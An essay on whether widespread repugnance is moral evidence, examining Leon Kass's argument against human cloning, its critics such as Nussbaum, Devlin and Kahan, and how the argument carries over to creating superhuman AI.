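# Moral repugnance as evidence about creating superhuman artificial minds

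## What it means to treat repugnance as evidence

On 23 February 1997 the British newspaper *The Observer* first reported that Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult ewe's cell. The technique had never fully worked in a mammal before, and people immediately began to discuss cloning humans. Within days President Clinton barred federal money for attempts to clone people and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to report on the ethics of human cloning. That year, 87% of Americans thought human cloning would be bad for humanity and 88% thought it morally wrong, according to *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning*, a review of polls for Gallup (Jones and Carroll, 2001).

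In June 1997, the bioethicist Leon Kass conceded in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an essay in *The New Republic*, that "revulsion is not an argument", but he held that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a deep wisdom that reason cannot fully articulate. He therefore took widespread horror at cloning as prima facie evidence of a violation, and placed the burden of argument on anyone who wanted to dismiss that horror as timidity or superstition.

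Many people now feel uneasy about superhuman AI, or superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Polls record this unease but don't always separate fear, disgust and moral objection, so "unease" here covers any mix of the three. Whether it is moral evidence, as Kass thought horror at cloning was, depends on which feelings people have, what those feelings are supposed to be evidence of, and how often people would have them if nothing were wrong.

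### What the feelings respond to

Each emotion involves its own judgment about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) uses the term "formal object" for the property a person implicitly ascribes to a thing by feeling a certain emotion about it. A hiker who fears a grizzly bear ascribes danger to it, and the fear fits if the bear is dangerous. Fear of superhuman AI can also fit or fail to fit, but even when it fits, it is a sign only of danger.

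To be angry is to see something as a slight or an injury. Moral anger responds to harm, violated rights and the offender's intentions, and it changes when those facts change. *Social Justifications for Moral Emotions* (Russell and Giner-Sorolla, 2011) reviews research in which people became less angry after learning that justice had been served. Someone who resents AI companies for risking other people's lives without asking them feels this kind of anger.

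Disgust starts as a response to contamination, such as rot, waste and disease. It often extends to people and practices, though psychologists disagree about how far. *The CAD Triad Hypothesis* (Rozin, Lowery and colleagues, 1999) matched anger to violations of individual rights, contempt to violations of community, and disgust to violations of "divinity", meaning purity and the religious or natural order. Russell and Giner-Sorolla argue in *Bodily-Moral Disgust* that moral disgust is clearly distinct from anger only when someone breaks a norm about the body, such as a taboo on incest or on eating certain animals. People also say that swindlers disgust them, but that disgust tends to occur with anger and behave like it. *CAD or MAD?* (2014) reports that anger is the main response even to purity offenses when they involve nothing that could carry disease.

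The dispute matters for AI because a computer system breaks no rule about sex, food or corpses. If the narrower accounts are right, a person who calls superhuman AI disgusting is probably angry about it, or is using a strong word for disapproval. Lee and Ellsworth's findings in *Maggots and morals* support this. Moral disgust shared its main features with anger, such as blaming an agent and wanting to punish, whereas physical disgust was closer to fear. Fear seems to have little to do with moral condemnation, so a poll showing that people fear superhuman AI does not by itself show that they judge it to be wrong. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, the more negative emotion of any kind an event aroused, the morally worse people judged it to be. But once the analysis controlled for anger, the link with fear was negligible and the link with disgust was much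 weaker.

Repugnance is a strong feeling that something must not be done, and a person may be unable to justify it by argument. Kass describes it as a response to "the violation of things that we rightfully hold dear", so on his account it includes a moral judgment from the start. He uses the word almost interchangeably with horror and revulsion, which is one reason critics so often answer his essay with theories of disgust.

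Some experimental evidence supports the part of the definition about lacking arguments. Russell and Giner-Sorolla asked 52 students to write down why they felt various emotions, including anger and disgust, toward pedophiles. Coders who did not know the hypothesis separated reasons that mentioned causes or consequences (pedophiles violate human rights) from bare evaluations (pedophiles are bad people). The students gave more reasons of the first kind for their anger than for their disgust. Ten students explained their disgust only by restating it, compared with one who did so for anger. A further experiment suggested that people give fewer such reasons for disgust because the reasons do not come to mind, not because they hold them back.

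A feeling that people can't justify may still be right, or it may be empty, so the failure to justify it should not by itself move anyone much in either direction. A skeptic who takes the failure as proof that the feeling is empty has trouble with the sample case, because there are excellent reasons to condemn child abuse, and the same students gave some of them when they explained their anger.

### Wrong in itself, dangerous, or unwanted

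Near the end of his essay, Kass calls for a declaration that human cloning is "unethical in itself and dangerous in its likely consequences", and adds that the overwhelming majority of Americans, and of the human race, would support it. These are three separate claims, and unease might support any one of them without supporting the others.

An act that is wrong in itself remains wrong even when it is safe and brings the expected benefits, whereas an objection based on danger no longer applies once the danger is gone. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission based its objection to cloning on danger. In June 1997 it found attempts to clone a child morally unacceptable "at this time" because the technique would expose the fetus and the child to unacceptable risks. It noted that some religious thinkers considered cloning intrinsically immoral and never justifiable, but it left the ethical concerns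 beyond safety to further public debate. In an enlarged version of the essay, Kass (1998) complained that once cloning became safe, the commission would have no agreed reason to object. The President's Council on Bioethics later tried to supply one. According to CBHD's *To Clone or Not to Clone*, the council's report made a case against cloning children that did not depend on the state of the technology.

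We can sort objections to superhuman AI with the same test. Suppose engineers built a superhuman mind that never escaped human control, never served a tyrant, and cured many diseases. People who objected only to the danger would have no objection left, while people who thought humans should not make such minds at all would have the same objection as before.

People's actual opinions seldom divide so neatly. In CNN/Time's *America* (1997), a February poll of 1,005 American adults, 89% called human cloning morally unacceptable and 69% said that the possibility scared them, so at least 58% must have given both answers. Jones and Carroll report that when a 2001 poll asked opponents for their reasons, about a third named their religious beliefs, 22% said that cloning interferes with individuality, 22% feared questionable uses, and 14% thought the technology very dangerous. The answer about individuality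 could belong on either side. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission treated a diminished sense of individuality as a psychological harm that a cloned child might suffer, which makes it a kind of danger. For Kass, genetic distinctiveness also symbolizes the uniqueness of each human life, so his objection would remain even if a cloned child felt content.

The appeal to majority backing is a political claim that people's wishes should decide. That claim can hold even if their feelings are not evidence about right and wrong. A town may vote to refuse a casino because its residents do not want one, and the vote binds the developer whether or not gambling is immoral. Democratic authority raises questions about who may decide, but a majority can have the right to forbid something and still be mistaken about whether it is wrong.

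### How far unease should move a belief

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Probability theory turns this into a rule for changing one's mind. Let "wrong" mean that creating superhuman minds is wrong in itself, and let "unease" mean that discomfort with the idea is widespread. Then:

**posterior odds = prior odds × P(unease if wrong) / P(unease if not wrong)**

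The prior odds are the odds a person would give the claim before taking the unease into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the unease supports the claim.

Suppose someone starts at even odds, or 50%, that creating superhuman minds is wrong, and that widespread unease would have a probability of 0.8 if it were wrong and 0.6 if it were not. Observing the unease multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, which makes them 4 to 3 and raises belief to about 57%. If the second probability were 0.2 instead, the odds would become 4 to 1 and belief would rise to 80%. If the two probabilities were equal, belief would stay at 50%, however intense the feeling and however many people shared it. The starting point also matters, since someone who began at 10% would move to about 13% with the first pair of probabilities and about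 31% with the second.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Defenders and critics of repugnance can often agree that a grave wrong would probably disturb many people, though even this is not certain, since slave-owning societies lived comfortably enough with slavery. They disagree mostly about the second figure, how common unease would be if nothing were wrong.

That figure is hard to estimate because doing so requires examples of harmless things that disturb people, and the parties may disagree about which things are harmless. In the CNN/Time poll, for example, 66% of respondents called cloning animals such as sheep a bad idea. Someone who sees no moral problem with cloning sheep will conclude that majorities readily recoil from harmless novelties, and will put the figure high. Someone who thinks cloning animals is also wrong will count the same 66% as a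 second case in which moral feeling was right. The poll can't settle their disagreement, because each has already used a moral judgment to interpret it.

Danger complicates the estimate further, because it gives people reason to be uneasy about superhuman AI whether or not creating it is wrong in itself. A well-founded fear raises the second figure, the probability of unease if such AI is not wrong in itself. Suppose that probability is 0.8 if the AI is dangerous and 0.2 if it isn't. If danger is as likely as not, the second figure is 0.5. With the first figure still at 0.8, belief that creating superhuman minds is wrong in itself rises from 50% to about 62%, rather than to the 80% it would reach if the second figure were 0.2. The better the grounds for fear, the weaker the unease is as evidence of anything else. The same formula applies to the claim that superhuman AI is too dangerous to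 build, but that claim needs its own pair of figures, and danger can also be assessed with other evidence, such as tests of the systems themselves.

If unease is evidence that creating superhuman minds is wrong, its absence must be evidence that it isn't. Suppose the probability of a calm public is 0.2 if creating them is wrong and 0.8 if it isn't. Observing calm would then lower belief that it is wrong from 50% to 20%. Kass would resist that inference for cloning. He complains in his essay that films, cartoons and jokes had "softened up" the public over thirty years, and he quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov on man's capacity to get used to everything. The reply is partly fair, because if people get used to wrongs and to harmless things at about the same rate, their later calm shows little. But it makes the first reaction the one that matters, and that reaction is also the one most likely to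 be affected by mere surprise.

### Evidence that can give way

The phrase "prima facie evidence" comes from the law, where it means evidence that suffices unless someone rebuts it. Philosophers speak of defeasible evidence, which counts until something outweighs it or shows its source to be unreliable. For example, a sour smell is a good reason to pour milk away. But if the carton was opened that morning and two people have drunk from it and liked it, their testimony may outweigh the smell. If the smell turns out to come from the dishcloth next to the carton, it is no longer a reason to pour the milk away.

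The claim that repugnance is defeasible evidence is fairly weak. Kass makes a stronger one, placing the burden of moral argument "entirely" on those who dismiss widespread repugnance. The formula does not support that in general, because a feeling that raises confidence from 50% to 57% is evidence but is hardly enough to make the other side do all the arguing.

A debunking argument traces a belief or feeling to a cause unconnected with the truth, as with the dishcloth and the smell, and concludes that the feeling gives the belief no support. Russell and Giner-Sorolla cite a well-known example from research on disgust. Experimenters briefly dip a thoroughly disinfected cockroach into a glass of juice, and people still think badly of the juice. Their disgust responds to the cockroach and would be the same whether the juice was clean or dirty, so it is not evidence about whether the juice is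 safe to drink. In the formula, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1.

People feel disgust in both kitchens, but it is evidence only about the milk. A debunker of unease about AI therefore has to do more than show that disgust is sometimes misleading. They must show that this unease would have arisen even if creating superhuman minds were perfectly innocent, say from prejudice or attachment to the familiar. If they show only that such causes often produce unease, the second figure would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and the unease would still be some evidence. If they succeed completely, our confidence that creating such minds is wrong should return to where it was before anyone mentioned the feeling, but no lower. Similarly, learning that the cockroach was disinfected doesn't prove that the juice is safe, since somebody may have left the juice out of the refrigerator for a week.

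## Kass's case that repugnance can express wisdom

Most of Kass's essay is about cloning itself, and his argument for trusting repugnance takes up only a few paragraphs. He kept those paragraphs almost word for word when he expanded the essay for a law review in 1998. As numbered steps, the argument runs like this:

1. People of very different kinds find human cloning repugnant. Kass mentions believers and atheists, humanists and scientists, and quotes Dolly's own creator, who said he "would find it offensive" to clone a person.
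2. Revulsion is not an argument, and people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them, though "not always for the better".
3. In crucial cases, however, repugnance expresses a deep wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. Nobody has an argument "fully adequate to the horror" of father-daughter incest (even with consent), sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, or even rape and murder.
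4. A person's failure to justify such horror fully does not make the horror suspect.
5. Repugnance at cloning belongs with these cases. Cloning repels people because they sense, at once and without argument, a violation of something they rightly value. Its strangeness and novelty are not the cause.
6. Widespread repugnance at cloning is therefore prima facie evidence of a violation, and anyone who dismisses it bears the burden of argument.

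In support of step 4, Kass says that we distrust people who say incest is wrong only because of the genetic risks of inbreeding. He has a point, since incest by a father who had had a vasectomy would carry no genetic risk but would be just as wrong.

The inference to step 6 is less secure. Kass writes that horror is the only fitting response to "pollution and perversion", and that "conversely" general horror is evidence of them. But general horror is weaker evidence the more often people are also horrified by harmless things.

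That makes step 5 important, and Kass, who had himself objected in 1972 to making "babies without sex", asserts it without arguing for it. He comes closest to testing it when he reports a friend's challenge. Suppose humans naturally reproduced without sex, and an inventor proposed introducing it, promising hybrid vigor and much more individuality. Would Kass defend asexual reproduction because it was natural? He answers that there could be no such humans, since only the lowest forms of life reproduce asexually. (He was wrong about the biology, since some species of whiptail lizard are all female and reproduce without males.) He adds that sexual desire gives an animal a richer relation to the world by turning it toward others of its kind. With the first answer he rejects the thought experiment. With the second he does address it, but he gives a reason for thinking sexual reproduction better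 that a person could accept without feeling any repugnance.

### How much the sample cases prove

Kass supports step 3 with simple concrete cases, which is where the economist Bryan Caplan, an ethical intuitionist, thinks moral theories should begin (Econlib, 2009). But people have good arguments against most of the acts Kass lists, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum sets them out in *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies* (2004). Rape and murder harm people who have not consented. A daughter who is a minor cannot consent to sex with her father, and sex with animals usually causes them great pain. Cannibals normally eat someone who has been killed, and if the person died naturally, the act is a gruesome variant of mutilating a corpse. Only mutilating a corpse remains a hard case, and Nussbaum would rather argue about it than assume that our revulsion is wise.

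Kass could reply that he never denied that these arguments exist and said only that none was fully adequate to the horror. This reply has some merit, since "It violated her autonomy" is a correct but strangely thin objection to rape. But on this reading, the examples support his case less. In each of them, we have an independent argument that the act is wrong, and that argument is part of how we know the horror is justified. The examples therefore show that horror can go deeper than the argument accompanying it, but not that horror is reliable without an argument, which is when someone would most need to rely on it.

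Kass's best example is father-daughter incest "even with consent". If the daughter were thirty, nobody had pressured her, and no child could result, most people would probably still condemn the father. Nussbaum does not really address this version, because she assumes that the daughter is a child. She does say that incest between adult siblings typically causes no disgust, and mentions the lovers in Wagner's *Die Walküre*, but an opera is weak evidence of how people react to incest in real life. A critic of Kass can still point out that a parent's power over a child does not end at eighteen. Anyone who would condemn the act even without that power is relying on repugnance alone, and the example cannot establish that they are right to do so.

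### The reasons Kass gives for the feeling

Kass also explains why people might need repugnance to notice what is wrong with cloning. He thinks Americans usually discuss reproductive technology in three ways. Some treat it as a neutral tool whose moral character depends on its users' motives. Others see a reproductive right, limited only by consent and bodily harm, and others value the chance to produce healthier or more gifted children. Kass finds all three acceptable in their place, but says they ignore what it means to bring a child into the world. Humans have bodies and descend from two family lines, and until now parents have had to accept whatever child arrived. He fears that people who forget this will treat the body as a mere instrument of the will, and that repugnance may then be "the only voice left" to defend the core of our humanity.

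He then tries to articulate the feeling, though he concedes that he can do so only in part. He begins with safety and consent. The Roslin team transferred 277 adult nuclei and implanted 29 embryos to get one live lamb, so an attempt on humans would be a dangerous experiment on a child who could not agree to it. This objection would weaken as the technique became safer, but his other three are supposed to hold however much it improves.

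One of Kass's objections to cloning concerns identity. A cloned child would have a genotype "that has already lived" and would be a late-born twin of one of the people raising it. Others would keep comparing the child with the original. The standard reply is that a clone of Mel Gibson would not be Mel Gibson. Kass answers that defenders of cloning also insist that nobody may clone an adult without that adult's consent. If genotype has nothing to do with identity, he asks, what would Gibson have to complain about? Kass also argues that cloning would confuse family relationships, since a girl cloned from her mother might look for a father and find her grandfather.

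He also objects that cloning would turn begetting into making. Parents who conceive a child ordinarily give it life "by what we are", whereas people who clone a child do so by what they "intend and design". In his view, a maker stands above the thing made, however excellent it is, so the parents and the cloned child would not begin as equals.

Finally, he calls cloning inherently despotic. Ordinary parents have hopes for their children, he writes, but cloning parents "will have expectations", because they have chosen a particular life as the pattern for a new one. Even if they were kind, they would be imposing their will on another person.

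A critic can dispute each of these objections with ordinary arguments. Identical twins share a genotype and are still two people, though neither grows up being measured against a life the other has already lived. A couple who cloned a basketball player might get a child who hated basketball, and Kass says that genotype is "not exactly destiny". He also admits that many parents already try to live through their children. The objection about making is the hardest to assess because it does not depend on predicting how the child would fare. It is also the closest to the claim that cloning is wrong in itself.

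But if Kass has these reasons, it is not obvious what the repugnance adds. If the feeling is a dim awareness of the same three objections, it adds little once he has stated them. A witness who says that a man "seemed wrong somehow" gives the police a lead, but if she later remembers that he was carrying her neighbor's television, they should not count the impression and the television as separate clues. If the feeling instead responds to something the objections miss, it might be further evidence, but Kass cannot say what it responds to, and he would have to show in some other way that it is reliable.

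The feeling is more useful before anyone has found the reasons. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse when the chart still looks normal, and a sensible doctor goes to check. The doctor has grounds for trusting her because the hospital can compare her past hunches with what happened to the patients, but there is no such neutral record for moral repugnance.

### Midgley, Devlin and Kahan

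The philosopher Mary Midgley (2000), in *Biotechnology and Monstrosity*, defends this earlier use of feeling. She argues that people find their way in the world partly through emotions that distinguish one thing from another. The sense that a piece of biotechnology is repugnant sometimes turns out to rest on legitimate objections, which people can, with time, spell out, weigh, and then endorse or dismiss. She opposes dismissing the response at the outset as "mere feeling".

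Midgley's position is more modest than Kass's and easier to defend. She does not assume a wisdom beyond the reach of reason, and she expects both those who feel the repugnance and those who don't to help work out what it is about. Her view also implies that an unexplained feeling should lose some of its force over time. If people have tried for thirty years to say what is wrong with a practice and failed, it is less likely that a good objection exists. Kass can reply that the wisdom was never fully expressible, but that reply could be used to defend any feeling.

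In a 1959 lecture, the English judge Patrick Devlin had given disgust a larger public role. He was answering the 1957 Wolfenden Report, which recommended that the law stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting adults. As Nussbaum reconstructs his argument, a society cannot last without a shared morality, so it may protect that morality by law as it protects its government. Devlin also wanted as much personal freedom as a society could safely allow, so he set the limits of toleration by the reactions of the ordinary reasonable person, "the man on the Clapham omnibus". If such a person reacted to some conduct with "intolerance, indignation, and disgust", the law might forbid it even when it harmed no one without their consent.

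The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had no evidence that societies fall apart when their sexual morality loosens. He also thought Devlin had confused a society that changes its morality with one that ceases to exist. Hart added that popular disgust may come from ignorance, superstition or misunderstanding, so legislators ought to examine its basis before turning it into law. In the mid-1960s criminal law theorists generally thought Hart had won outright, but opinion has since become less settled. Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, notes that well over half of the contributors to a journal's 2013 special issue on the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book thought Devlin had the stronger argument.

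Even if those contributors are right, Devlin's argument does not help Kass much. Devlin uses disgust as evidence of what a society cares about, and it is good evidence. If a practice disgusts nearly everyone on the bus, their society does not accept it. Kass, however, believes his own society has gone badly wrong about sex, marriage and the body. He trusts repugnance because he thinks it may have survived the corruption. Nussbaum points out that he therefore cannot share Devlin's reason for trusting it, which is that the culture produced it.

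The legal scholar Dan Kahan wanted to put disgust to egalitarian use. *The Anatomy of Disgust in Criminal Law* (Kahan, 1998) begins with two men who killed out of disgust at homosexuality. Stephen Carr watched two women making love at a campsite and shot them, killing one. The court refused to accept his revulsion as grounds for reducing the charge from murder to manslaughter. Richard Bernardski shot two gay men dead, and the judge, who openly shared his feelings, gave him a sentence like those for manslaughter. Kahan asks which judge was right. It is a good question because it treats disgust as containing a judgment about its object, which can be false. On that view, a court can call Bernardski's disgust mistaken without rejecting all disgust.

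Clark and Fessler (2015), in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research*, quote Kahan's conclusion about disgust, that liberals should "reform its objects" rather than try to abolish it. He thought hate-crime laws already did this by making bigots the objects of revulsion. He also thought that liberals who gave up disgust would be declaring "a unilateral cease-fire" while brutal regimes went on using it. Clark and Fessler add that people also feel disgust at hypocrisy, betrayal and racism. Disgust at interracial marriage was once common among Americans, many of whom are now disgusted by the laws against it.

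This is a good reply to anyone who thinks disgust belongs to conservatives, but it has a gap as a defense of Kass. Kahan's liberals must already know that bigotry is vile before they teach people to find it revolting, so disgust strengthens a judgment they reached by other means. Kahan also makes a stronger claim, quoted by Nussbaum, that disgust is "essential to perceiving and condemning cruelty". If people could not notice cruelty without disgust, disgust would be evidence in Kass's sense. But Nussbaum observes that societies have often enjoyed cruelty to powerless people, so disgust is often absent when it is most needed. *Against the Yuck Factor* (2014) rejects even the more modest use of disgust as a social tool, on the grounds that "a tool that cannot be controlled is a bad tool". Disgusting things seem to contaminate whatever they touch, so it is hard to direct disgust at an attitude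 without also degrading people.

### Which cases are crucial

Kass says that repugnance expresses wisdom "in crucial cases", but he gives no rule for recognizing them. If a crucial case is one in which repugnance is wise, the claim is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about cloning. Nussbaum, whose larger complaint is that disgust often serves prejudice, presents the problem as a dilemma. Jews, mixed-race couples and the novels of James Joyce all aroused widespread repugnance in the past. Either the repugnance was wise in all these cases, which is monstrous to say, or it was sometimes wrong, and Kass needs a criterion for telling when.

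The dilemma is sound, but Nussbaum overstates what follows from it when she says that Kass wants a ban "without engaging in further reflection or argument". He spends much of the essay arguing. Repugnance also has some value as evidence even without a rule for telling which cases mark real wrongs. Suppose that six in ten of the widespread repugnances of the past had done so. Someone who couldn't sort them should give the next one about a 60% chance of marking a real wrong, other things being equal, and that would justify a careful look. A rule would still be very useful, especially for superhuman AI, which is so new that nobody can look back and see how the repugnance turned out.

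Judging by the end of the essay, a case might be crucial because a mistake would be irreversible. Kass admits there that a ban on cloning might prove to be a mistake, but he wants one anyway because he thinks some interventions in the human body and mind would change human nature, probably permanently. This reasoning does not need strong evidence that cloning is gravely wrong. If wrongly permitting cloning would be ten times as bad as wrongly forbidding it, a ban would make sense to anyone who put the chance of a grave wrong above one in eleven.

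This is probably the best reading of "crucial", but it is a rule about when to act on weak evidence and doesn't make the evidence stronger. The factor of ten is also disputable. People who share Kass's horror will find it too low, while people who see a clone as a late-born twin with an unusual family tree will see no reason to accept it. The rule would also have been dangerous in the past, because opponents of interracial marriage believed they too were preventing a permanent disaster.

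Apart from murder, Kass's examples all concern sex or the treatment of the dead, and he thinks that cloning, too, violates the natural facts of birth and kinship. Trusting repugnance only on these subjects would not rule out some of its worst errors, which were about sex and kinship. Disgust at mixed-race couples, for example, concerned who should have children with whom.

Kass also stresses how many different kinds of people recoil from cloning, and this breadth is a better rule for deciding which repugnance to trust. Repugnance that believers and atheists share is less likely to come from one group's doctrine, and the people a prejudice targets are less likely to share it. The rule would exclude much of the disgust on Nussbaum's list, but also some that Kass wants to keep. Clark and Fessler point out that most human societies have allowed men to have several wives, which is awkward for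 Kass, who regards monogamous marriage as part of the natural order. They conclude that disgust reveals the commitments of the person who feels it, and that Kass is wrong to treat it as a sign of an objective moral fact.

Devlin's own safeguard was that the public should ask whether they still found homosexuality abominable when they considered it "calmly and dispassionately". That would weed out reactions that depend on surprise or a lurid newspaper story, but it would not have removed the prejudice he was defending, which a great many people in 1959 held calmly.

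In *Being Appropriately Disgusted*, the philosopher Brian Besong proposes judging disgust by the character of the person who feels it. He grants that disgust can mislead. In one of his examples, a man named Roger condemns a coworker's interracial marriage because it disgusts him, and his belief is unjustified. In another, Ed throws balloons full of urine at his wife during a water fight, and Besong thinks disgust helps to justify the belief that Ed wronged her. The difference, he says, is that disgust is appropriate to urine and not to interracial marriage. He explains what makes disgust appropriate using Aquinas's idea of prudence, or right reason applied to action. The more prudent a person is, the better justified their moral beliefs are, and prudence also requires justice, temperance and courage.

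The balloon example does not show what Besong needs it to show. Ed wrongs his wife partly by making her feel disgusted, which is unpleasant, just as he would wrong her by making her feel cold. Her disgust is part of the injury, but Kass's argument requires disgust to detect a wrong that exists whether or not anyone is disgusted.

The appeal to prudence is more promising, because we often trust the reactions of people who have shown good judgment elsewhere. If a friend who is hard to shock and has usually been right about people recoils from a proposal, that should count as some evidence against it. But prudent people disagree, and they can share the errors of their time. Aristotle, from whom Aquinas took his account of prudence, defended slavery. Relying on the prudent also fits badly with Kass's appeal to "the widespread repugnances of humankind", since it gives some people's feelings more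 weight than others', and a poll does not record which respondents are wise.

With Midgley's procedure, we can sort cases without first deciding who is wise. Defenders of the laws against interracial marriage gave false reasons for their disgust, such as biological harm to children, while people who feel horror at cruelty can point to the victim's real suffering. But anyone who sorts repugnances this way is using reasons to decide which feelings to trust, and so can no longer claim, as Kass does, that the feeling has an authority that the reasons lack.

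## Carrying the argument from cloning to superhuman AI

Few authors, if any, have explicitly applied Kass's argument to AI. The closest discussions concern changes to human beings. McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, suppose that Kass would extend his view to a range of enhancement technologies. Goldin (2023), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, discusses opponents of transhumanism, the project of using medical technology to turn human nature into something better. Some of these opponents say we have a duty to preserve human nature, and Goldin asks how anyone would know which part of it we must protect. He thinks that Kass's appeal to repugnance "too easily lends itself to the defense of irrational bias".

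A superhuman AI could leave human bodies and genes unchanged, so these writers don't settle whether Kass's argument would apply to it. But people have expressed disgust at thinking machines since at least the 1970s, and their words give some idea of whether that disgust resembles the horror at cloning.

### Disgust at thinking machines

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed when people treated it as a sympathetic companion. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he described two kinds of computing project that he thought scientists should refuse. The first, such as a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to computers, ought to cause "feelings of disgust in every civilized person" (quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes). The second, such as automatic speech recognition,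 would have irreversible side effects that nobody could entirely foresee. He added that these judgments had moral force only for himself.

Kass never makes that concession, but elsewhere in the book Weizenbaum sounds much like him. On whether scientists must justify stopping research on recombinant DNA (genes spliced together in a laboratory), Weizenbaum suggests that the duty to spare life "the madness of treating everything as an object" is reason enough. "Why does it have to be explained?" he asks. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) replies that the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions if scientists give no reasons for theirs. He is also unpersuaded by Weizenbaum's advice to obey one's "inner voice", because nobody knows what another person's conscience tells them, and so "we do not necessarily feel safer knowing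 it has been consulted".

Weizenbaum gave reasons for much of what he opposed. The AI pioneer John McCarthy saw no objection to psychotherapy by computer if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that lobotomy "cures" certain mental disorders too. He feared that a machine's patients would learn to regard themselves as mere objects. This is a warning of harm to people's idea of themselves, not to their safety. It does not depend on the machine being stupid, since Weizenbaum saw "no way to put a bound" on how intelligent a computer could become. He held only that its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs, because it would not have learned about the world as a person does.

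In a 2016 documentary, the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki reacts more viscerally when a team shows him a zombie-like figure with AI-generated movements. One presenter explains that the figure feels no pain and does not treat its head as important, so it uses its head like a foot, according to The Mary Sue's *Hayao Miyazaki Criticizes AI-Generated Zombie Clip as "Insult to Life Itself"*. Miyazaki thinks of a disabled friend who struggles to lift a stiff arm for a high five. He says he is "utterly disgusted", that whoever made the clip has no idea what pain is, and that "this is an insult to life itself".

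404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is Insult to Life Itself* describes him as having "famously called artificial intelligence" an insult to life, but he was reacting to an animation of a single crawling zombie. The reason for his repugnance was the makers' apparent indifference to suffering, and he might well have said the same if a person had animated the figure by hand. Resonate's *Studio Ghibli's Hayao Miyazaki calls AI generated animation 'an insult to life itself'* (2016) reports that a member of the team hoped to build a machine "that can draw like humans do", and the documentary also shows Miyazaki saying, "We humans are losing faith in ourselves." This remark is closer to the subject of superhuman AI, but it expresses sorrow more than disgust, and the sorrow is about the people who want such a machine.

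The novelist Paul Kingsnorth comes closest to Kass in refusing to argue. In *Rage Against the Machine*, an essay on the internet and AI, he writes "I won't try to prove anything" and says the whole development "disturbs me at a deep level". But he does offer an explanation. Some AI developers had told a journalist that they felt a responsibility to "usher" a new form of intelligence into the world. Kingsnorth asks who is being ushered in, and suspects something demonic. He also cites a survey in which over half of AI developers put the chance of human extinction at ten percent or more, so his essay combines unease with theology and a warning of harm.

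The theology is more prominent in Kingsnorth's book *Against the Machine*. Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?* (2025) describes him as a recent convert to Orthodox Christianity, and Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge* reports that the book identifies "the Machine", his name for modern technological culture, as the Antichrist. Anyone who accepts this doctrine has an excellent reason to oppose superhuman AI. Other readers may still share Kingsnorth's feeling, but they should ask how much it depends on the doctrine.

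### The argument rebuilt

With superhuman AI in place of cloning, Kass's argument would run like this:

1. People of very different kinds feel uneasy about creating minds superior to their own.
2. Unease is not an argument, and people now live calmly with some machines that once alarmed them.
3. In crucial cases, however, repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words.
4. A person's failure to say exactly what is wrong with creating a superhuman mind therefore does not make the unease suspect.
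5. This unease belongs with the crucial cases. People sense that creating such a mind would violate something they rightly value, and its strangeness is not what troubles them.
6. The unease is therefore prima facie evidence that creating superhuman AI is wrong in itself, and anyone who dismisses it bears the burden of argument.

Step 3 is no stronger or weaker here than it was for cloning. But step 1 is now about unease, while step 3 is about repugnance. According to Kass, the words people most often used about cloning included "grotesque", "revolting" and "repugnant". If people mostly call superhuman AI frightening, then steps 3 and 4 are about a different feeling from the one in step 1, and the conclusion doesn't follow. A defender of the argument would need evidence that much of the unease is moral repugnance.

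Step 5 is harder to defend for AI than for cloning. Most of what Kass lists as repellent about cloning concerns reproduction and the family, such as a woman giving birth to a copy of her dead father, a child conceived to replace one who died, and embryos frozen as a supply of spare organs. None of these has a close counterpart in AI. The last items on the list, the "Frankensteinian hubris" of creating human life and the idea of man playing God, do carry over. Kass also says that people find cloning more revolting because they feel oppressed by probably being unable to stop it. Kingsnorth has the same complaint about AI ("Nobody has to consent"), but resentment at having no say is an objection to how the decision is being made.

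Kass's objection to making children instead of begetting them also changes when applied to AI. Computers have always been made, and there is nothing sinister about making one. The objection would not apply to a superhuman AI that was merely a tool. It would apply to one that was a mind with interests of its own, but in a stranger form, because the makers would claim authority over something wiser than themselves and might lose that authority.

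The burden of argument in step 6 is also heavier for AI. Kass could say that almost no one found the reasons offered for cloning compelling, so a ban would have disappointed a few infertile couples and grieving parents. A ban on superhuman AI might delay cures for diseases that kill millions of people. A defender of the argument can answer that the possible losses from creating superhuman AI are also far larger and may be permanent. As with Kass's case for a ban, both points are about when to act on the unease, not how strong it is as evidence.

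### What the unease might protect

If step 5 is right, creating a superhuman mind must violate something of value, and one candidate is human judgment in human affairs. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum, describes his worry that computers would offer a pretense of sympathy and that people would find it hard to contest a computer's decisions. A prisoner whom a judge refuses to release can at least speak to someone who knows what it is to be locked in a room. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) was otherwise critical of Weizenbaum's book, but he agreed that compassion and judgment need the lifelong experience of being human, "of having shared love".

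This is a serious reason to keep machines out of some jobs, but it is not obviously a reason never to create them. A superhuman AI could be used just to design turbines, for example. The defender's best reply is that people would not limit it to such work. If a hospital had an AI that was the world's best diagnostician, a doctor who overruled it and lost the patient would have a lot to explain, and before long few doctors would overrule it. That seems likely enough, but it is a prediction about how people would use the machine, and laws could change that.

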